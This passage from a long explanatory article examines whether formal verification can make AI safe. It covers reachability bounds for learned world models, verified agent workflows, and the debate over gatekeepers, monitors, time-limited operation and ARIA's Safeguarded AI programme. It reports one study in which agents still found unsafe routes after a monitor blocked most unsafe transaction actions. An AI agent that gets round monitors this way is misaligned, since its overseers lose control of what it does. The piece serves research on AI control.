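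For a proof to cover the real system, the verifier has to add a ball of radius ε to the computed set at every step. Any artificial growth from the method compounds with the growth from L.

### Where ε and L come from

The recursion needs an ε that holds at every state the plan might visit, which a low average error on test data does not provide. Planning makes this worse because a planner compares many possible futures and picks the one that looks best, so it tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same problem and lists remedies, including regularly correcting long predictions with new observations.

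The constant L is also hard to find, because the true rule f is unknown. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) gets the same bound using the Lipschitz constant of the learned model instead, which an analyst can bound by examining the network. In that version, ε only has to hold at the states the real system visits, though nobody knows in advance which states those are.

The bound can be very loose because it assumes that errors never cancel and that every error points in the direction the system stretches most. Neumaier's matrix from the section on wrapping can stretch a vector by a factor of 10.3 in one step, so L = 10.3 in ordinary distance, but errors only double per step in the long run. *From Global to Local* (2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with an estimate of how far sampled runs drift apart. The resulting certificate is less conservative but only probabilistic.

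A model can also predict the state K steps ahead in a single calculation, so that no prediction becomes the input to another. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) shows that this gives a tighter bound whenever the error of the direct prediction is below ε·(1 + L + … + L^(K−1)). A proof would still require a bound on that error for every sequence of K actions. With two control variables and K = 50, the predictor has 100 control inputs, so checking it by splitting would run into the exponential growth described earlier. A safety proof must also cover the intermediate states, which a single prediction of the endpoint leaves out.

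*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, to limit how much a predicted state can change per step. The distance a prediction can travel in H steps therefore grows at most linearly with H. This prevents predictions from exploding but does not ensure they are accurate, because the same limit would apply to a model that always predicted movement in the wrong direction.

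### Bounds on averages

Many results on world models concern expected return, the average total reward a system collects. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the simulation lemma bounds the error in this average when it is predicted with an inaccurate model. The bound usually uses total variation to measure the model's error. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to any event.

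If this difference is at most ε at each step, the predicted probability of any event within H steps is off by at most H·ε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this bound is 0.1. The bound grows linearly with H and does not depend on L.

For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the error in the total reward is at most about ε·H²/2, which is 5 out of a possible 100 when ε = 0.001 and H = 100. This bound grows with the square of the horizon, while the bound on the error in the average reward per step grows linearly. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) similarly finds that errors in predicting states contribute quadratically and errors in predicting rewards contribute linearly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the simulation lemma's bound so that it is tight, including its constants. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms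 for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the remaining dependence on the horizon is structural, so progress must come from training better models.

Bounds from the simulation lemma avoid exponential growth because they do not depend on how far a predicted state is from the true one. Suppose a deterministic system moves to 5.000 and the model predicts 5.001. Because the two states differ, the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is vacuous after one step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts the simulation lemma with Lipschitz bounds, which depend on how close the prediction is.

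An accurate estimate of a plan's average return can also miss a small chance of disaster. An error of 5 in an expected return of 100 is enough to miss a 5 percent chance of losing everything.

### Bounds on the chance of failure

A probability bound is an upper limit on the chance that anything goes wrong during the plan. The simplest version, the union bound, adds up the chances of failure at each step. If each is at most 0.0001, the total is at most 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 1,000. After 10,000 steps the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

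Dalrymple and colleagues give a slightly stronger formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given everything that has happened so far, then a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent. To guarantee 99 percent safety over the same number of steps, ε must be about one in a million.

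Showing that a learned model is this reliable takes a lot of data. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan et al., 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sorts the model's errors on transitions held out from training and takes one of the largest as the error limit. To keep the total chance of failure over T steps below δ, the paper allows δ/T per step. With fewer than T/δ − 1 held-out transitions, the error limit becomes infinite. This minimum is 399 transitions for 95 percent confidence over 20 steps, but 999,999 for 99 percent over 10,000 steps.

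Nath and colleagues then compute tubes, sets around the planned path that should contain the true states with the required probability. The robot's feedback controller limits how far errors spread. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. The arm obeyed the limit in 94 percent of trials when the planner used the tubes, and in at most 31 percent when it used the same limit without them. In another task, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle. They avoided it in every trial with the tubes, and in at most 78 percent without them.

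The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration data, but the planner chooses where the robot goes, which can change the errors. Nath and colleagues collect varied calibration data and keep the tubes within familiar regions to make this assumption more plausible. The theorem also uses linear equations for deviations from the plan and has no separate term for linearisation error.

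### Proofs with learned camera models

The most direct tests of reachability analysis on learned world models involve controllers that steer by camera. Verifying such a controller requires a model of what the camera would show in each state, and no equation provides this. Researchers therefore train a network to generate the image, then verify the closed loop formed by that network, the controller and the equations of motion.

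In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) bounded the reachable states of four systems with two to four state variables over 20 steps. Their network generates one image per state. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks, which also take random numbers as input to vary the image. The verifier has to cover the full range of those numbers, which made the bounds on how well the system met its specification 1.9 to 69 times as wide as with the deterministic network.

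Most of the remaining over-approximation came from the image and controller networks, not the equations of motion. Geng and colleagues therefore split the starting set along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. For a cart balancing a pole, with an 800-second limit, this left 8 percent of the starting set undecided, compared with 22 percent when they split every variable.

A network that generates one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add these conditions as extra inputs with fixed ranges. Their verified example is a car that must brake before an obstacle. It has two state variables, distance and speed, and the horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each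 cell safe or find an unsafe run from it.

| Camera model | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. In the greyscale version, the last fifth of the cells took about 880 of the 1,043 hours. Working backwards from the collision decided 3,774 of the safe cells, more than any other method, because the forward sets became looser as they grew.

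The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, but the number of state variables affects computing time more than image size does. With four variables, each split into 100 divisions as before, there would be 100 million cells, which would take about ten million GPU-hours at the greyscale version's average time per cell.

These proofs cover the system with the drawn images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the images matched held-out frames from a driving simulator, but they have no formal bound on the difference between the model and a camera. Nobody has proved a value for ε in the recursion. Geng and colleagues also compared complete runs. Over 20 steps, their modelled systems differed from the ones with real camera images by an average of 0.07 to 4.5 percent of the state range. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 20 starting states per system and is not a worst-case bound.

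Other researchers try to prove that results about a model also hold for the system it represents. World models often compress observations into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), a safety certificate for the latent state carries over to the original system if the two approximately match as they evolve. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) restricts the kinds of network used for compression so that a finite model of the latent states remains a sound abstraction of the original system.

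### Plans made of discrete steps

A plan to edit files or call software tools moves between discrete states instead of through continuous space. A computer can store these states exactly and does not need to enclose a tilted shape in a box, so geometric wrapping disappears. Model error can also disappear. In an example by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates a program into another language, and the world model only has to describe the allowed inputs and what an attacker can do.

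The difficulty is the number of states. One hundred yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. An agent built on a language model often chooses its next action based on the whole record of the task so far. If each tool call can return ten different results, 50 calls can produce 10⁵⁰ different records.

Verifiers can merge states to reduce their number, but this loses information. Suppose an agent either backs up a file and deletes the original, or does neither, both of which are safe. If the verifier stores the possible values of each fact separately, it records that the backup may or may not exist and that the original may or may not be gone. This allows an impossible combination, in which the original is gone and there is no backup, so the verifier raises a false alarm. The combination is the discrete counterpart of the impossible corner of the car's box.

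A single wrong character in a command can delete the wrong folder, so no useful Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of an error by its size. Probability bounds still apply because they depend on how often the model is wrong, not on how large its errors are.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, writes that methods for constructing provably correct behaviour need explicit, finite models and are impractical in open-ended settings because they explore large state spaces exhaustively. Existing estimates of the error from merging states are conservative and often assume that the system has already explored everywhere. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so its model predicts that the shortcut is safe.

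### Verified workflows for language-model agents

Some software for building agents represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to a language model or tool, or a request for human approval, and the links show which steps can follow which. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) extract these graphs automatically and check them before the agent runs.

One check detects dead ends. In the email example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Another check can confirm that every path to a sensitive tool passes through human approval. Users can also write rules about order, such as requiring human review after each draft. The program turns each rule into a small state machine and searches all combinations of graph node and rule state.

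The search computes exact reachability on the graph for runs of any length. It visits each combination of node and rule state at most once and stops when it finds no new ones, so loops add no further work. A graph of 5,000 nodes and a rule with two states give at most 10,000 combinations. The basic checks on an artificial graph of that size took about 105 milliseconds.

The 18 workflows in the main test had only 5 to 12 nodes each. Xavier and colleagues wrote them to include typical faults, and the program found structural defects in five. It also found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed.

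The program is fast because the graph records little beyond which step the agent has reached. It leaves out what the language model wrote, which file a tool changed and whether the person approving an action understood it. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about the environment would turn 5,000 nodes into about 5 million states, and adding 100 would give about 6 × 10³³. The program also assumes that the agent can take every conditional branch, so it can report paths that never occur in practice. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this causes false alarms. If the agent changes its own graph while running, the proof no longer applies, and the program has to check the new graph.

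Open-ended agents write their plans as they go, so there may be no fixed graph to check. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Monitoring agents as they run is the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

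A specification can be wrong before any over-approximation error builds up. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, even a perfect verifier proves the wrong statement.

Checking actions one at a time does not make the whole plan safe either. In a study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues give little weight to most of the field's main findings, including the translation figures, until others repeat them.

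## Arguments over whether the record counts against provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof could control AI systems far more intelligent than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. They want proofs for machines as well as software, so that DNA synthesisers would not run and drones would not fly without a proof of safety.

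The largest nonlinear problem in ARCH-COMP has 15 differential equations plus algebraic constraints, and the FABRIC and quadrotor proofs stop at six state variables and 50 steps. In the experiments in earlier sections, the analysts usually had equations for the system. A general-purpose AI agent would act among people, markets and other software, with far more variables, longer plans and no agreed equations. If error grows the same way for such an agent, step-by-step bounds on its effects would soon become vacuous.

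This is an extrapolation, and none of those experiments tested it. The selection of examples also biases the record in both directions. Researchers tend to pick systems their tools can handle, which makes the tools look better than they are. But most tests take the system as given, which makes the tools look worse than they would on the easy-to-verify systems that Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to design.

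### Missing models and missing data

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody has the models or the measurements that a proof about the physical world would start from. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He does not discuss over-approximation error.

One of his examples is a proof that a new virus is harmless. He argues that predicting the virus's effects precisely would require simulating it and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also scarce. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

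Earlier results suggest that a direct reachability calculation would be hard. Tracking the position and velocity of 2 billion atoms takes 12 billion variables. The billion-variable heat problem was smaller and linear, with only one unknown.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework with Dalrymple and colleagues, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a proof needs a sound over-approximation, not a precise simulation. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, an analyst could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check that no pair could let the virus into a cell. The model would cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. It would be loose, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not be vacuous.

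This check avoids a long horizon by looking at one event that every infection requires, so it covers only harms that depend on that event. It would miss another route Dickson mentions, inserting a harmful sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The analyst would also need a proven limit on the error in predicting how proteins interact.

Ammann replies that the starting data need not be complete, because a proof may need only the fact that a temperature stays below 50. Reachability analysis supports this, since it always starts from a set of possible states. But the size of that set matters. In the earlier linearisation example, a starting radius of 0.09 shrank towards zero, while one of 0.11 grew without limit. Coarse data may be enough for a system whose states converge but useless for one whose states spread apart.

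Ammann accepts a similar limit. She thinks the approach is best suited to fields that have solid scientific models and are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. This removes much of the disagreement about general-purpose agents, because those agents act in environments that include people.

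A commenter on Ammann's reply, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls the promise of non-vacuous over-approximations "risible". The commenter asks for a working demonstration and adds that monitoring a system as it runs would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee.

The second point is weak, because a proof covers the model and a monitor checks whether the model still fits. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the rubber on the bat. Nobody has proved a limit on this approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves differently than it did in the simulation and switch to a backup controller. This works if the monitor reacts before harm occurs and the backup is safe.

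### Systems designed for proof

Critics often point out that no algorithm can verify every possible program. Omohundro replies that engineers only need to verify the programs they choose to build. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he accepts that bounding a network with intervals, zonotopes or similar shapes is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind current language models. He instead proposes a gatekeeper, a small trusted program that allows each action only after checking the AI system's proof that the action meets a specification.

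A gatekeeper avoids the growth of error through the network's layers, because the proof has to cover only what the action does, not how the network chose it. For a robot's 100-step plan, the proof must still bound the states of the robot and its surroundings over all 100 steps, whichever system writes the proof.

Omohundro has a separate answer to the claim that complex systems cannot be predicted far ahead. A weight on a frictionless spring has energy

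E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. The energy never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). This proves a permanent bound without following the motion. In suitable units, the weight moves like a point of the rotating square, for which repeated boxing gave exponential growth.

A small disturbance can invalidate this proof. If a force always pushes in the direction of motion, it adds energy on every swing, and no fixed bound holds unless friction or a controller removes that energy. Another participant in the discussion doubted that minds built from neural networks obey such a simple law. Omohundro agreed that their detailed behaviour would be hard to predict, but said engineers could still constrain it and prove that the constraints hold.

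Advocates of provably safe AI also often cite bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Omohundro wants to write engineers' design rules in Lean, so that a computer can check any design an AI system proposes.

One critic objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro's answer is to specify what an adversary can do and prove safety against all of it, using branch and bound to rule out whole regions of possible actions at once. This is sound, but the computation needed for splitting becomes a problem again, because every quantity the adversary controls adds a dimension to the search.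 The method therefore suits an adversary who controls few quantities.

### Narrow properties

A narrow property can make a proof much easier, as in the DNA synthesiser example. Omohundro explains that a biosafety board would supply a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He says that he and Tegmark did not expect the machine to work out which sequences are harmful.

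This replaces a question about years of biology with a single check, so no error accumulates. It also handles irreversible actions, because the check happens before the machine acts. The board still has to answer the biological question, and the machine will reject every safe sequence not on the list.

A list of permitted actions is less useful when nobody can name the useful actions in advance. A second critic gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every server the program might contact.

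Omohundro would verify the infrastructure instead. If engineers prove that no request can corrupt a server's data, nothing an AI system sends can corrupt it. This is a good answer for software, because engineers can replace a server with one they have verified, but they can't do that with the people who read an agent's messages. Another commenter on Ammann's reply to critics asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. She gives no method for this in the reply and leaves chatbots out of scope.

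Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, a researcher now at ARIA, the British research agency discussed below, replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but the allowance has to cover the whole plan, and even a tiny chance of model error at each of thousands of steps can add up to the full allowance.

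### Short horizons and irreversible actions

In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a verifier approves another period. Ammann adds the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler backup could still bring it to safety. Each check may therefore need to cover only about the next two steps.

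Pek and Althoff's car uses the same principle, and their tests show it can work with short calculations. But the short check relies on knowing which states are recoverable. Suppose an agent opens a valve at a dam, nobody can close it after step 3, and the water reaches a town at step 50. A two-step search for flooding would find none. A two-step check of recoverability would stop the agent, but only if someone had already worked out that opening the valve leads to a flood 50 steps later.

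The long calculation is therefore unavoidable unless an invariant replaces it. For the car, a formula for the safe distance to the vehicle ahead is enough, but nobody has a comparable formula for everything an open-ended agent might do.

Shutting down is not always safe either. Switching off the controller of a power grid could cause the blackout that the proof was meant to prevent. Such a system needs a backup controller with its own proof, and if that proof has to cover a long period, it has the same problem as the original proof.

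A verifier can't rely on undoing an irreversible action, so it must either forbid the action or prove that all its consequences are acceptable. Forbidding every such action would rule out most payments and messages. Sometimes a limit on the total damage is enough. If an agent may make 100 payments of at most £50 each, it can lose at most £5,000, whatever it buys. A spending cap of £5,000 gives the same bound over any number of steps. These limits bound the money lost but not the effects of what the agent buys, and the harm from a leaked password or a released pathogen has no natural limit.

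### What cheaper proofs could change

People have rarely used formal verification on large systems because writing proofs took too long. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI has begun to reduce this labor. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third.

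In 2024, Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. AI systems went further in October and November 2026, producing machine-checked proofs that settled major open problems. One of these proofs, from OpenAI, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about models, specifications and data, where he saw much less evidence of progress. Tegmark and Omohundro also conceded that turning an AI system's knowledge into formal models might require human-level general intelligence. Ammann still describes writing the right specification and assumptions for a real system as "genuinely hard".

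The effect on reachability depends on which kind of growth limits the proof. Let a be the true growth per step, s the extra fraction that the method adds, and ε the model's error at each step. The radius of the computed set then obeys

r(k+1) = a·(1 + s)·r(k) + ε

Suppose the starting radius is 0.001 and a proof is useful while the radius is at most 1.

| True growth a | Artificial growth s | Model error ε | Useful steps |
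|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10% | 0.001 | 34 |
| 1.05 | 10% | 0 | 47 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.001 | 79 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 141 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.001 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.001 | no limit |

Better proof search could reduce s. An AI system might find better coordinates, a higher-order bound or an invariant that people had missed. It might even find an algorithm for nonlinear systems that avoids wrapping, as the running sum does for linear ones. The last two rows show that this would help most when the system contracts but the method adds enough error to make the computed set grow. Removing that error extends the horizon from 85 steps to any number of steps.

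If the system itself spreads its states apart, removing all the artificial growth extends the horizon only from 34 to 79 steps. A perfect model would extend it to 141. Extending it further would require measuring the starting state more precisely or changing the system.

AI could help with the second remedy by designing a controller that makes the system contract, which would lower *a*. This is the strongest form of the argument for designing systems around their proofs, and the verified neural controllers already benefit from it. But a controller can only influence what it can act on, so a robot that can correct its own position still can't make the people around it more predictable.

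Proof search cannot reduce ε, the model's error, because that error depends on how the real system behaves. AI may help people build better models and choose more informative experiments, but someone still has to make the measurements. A formal proof can show what follows from ε = 0.001, but it cannot show that 0.001 is the right value for a kitchen or a market.

Checking a proof can also take a long time. Programs check each line quickly, but a proof by splitting has at least one line for every piece. Dividing each of 12 variables into 100 parts gives 10^24 pieces, which would take about 32 billion years to check at a million pieces per second. AI would have to find a much shorter proof, which may not exist.

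Omohundro has argued, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, that every safety property that holds has a proof. The theorem applies only to statements that are true in every possible interpretation of the axioms, and it sets no limit on the length of the proof. For programs in general, the claim is false. If every program that never fails had a proof of this in some reliable proof system, a computer could determine whether any program ever fails by running it while searching for the proof. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Designing programs with a proof in mind avoids this difficulty, but it does not help with existing programs.

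### ARIA's change of direction

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann succeeded him. The original plan was to show that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for gatekeepers.

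In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into software tools for modelling and proof.

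ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency says that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the updated programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

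None of these reasons is a failure to control over-approximation error, so the change is not direct evidence for the pessimists. But the cancelled round could have funded the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable but would not settle the question, because programs have exact discrete states and are not subject to geometric wrapping.

Ammann's thesis keeps the wider goal of tools that eventually handle continuous motion, random disturbances and neural networks, with applications that may later include energy and transport. She accepts that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She suggests training networks to provide certificates, which she expects to be far easier to check than to find. For barrier certificates, whether checking is that much easier depends on how many pieces the checker needs.

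ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research that bears directly on long horizons, including work on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises, so researchers can use it to bound the probability of failure without computing a reachable set for every step.

By 2 December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page listed no verification results from them. The page also described a cyber-physical project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, but the page included no safety proof for a working system.
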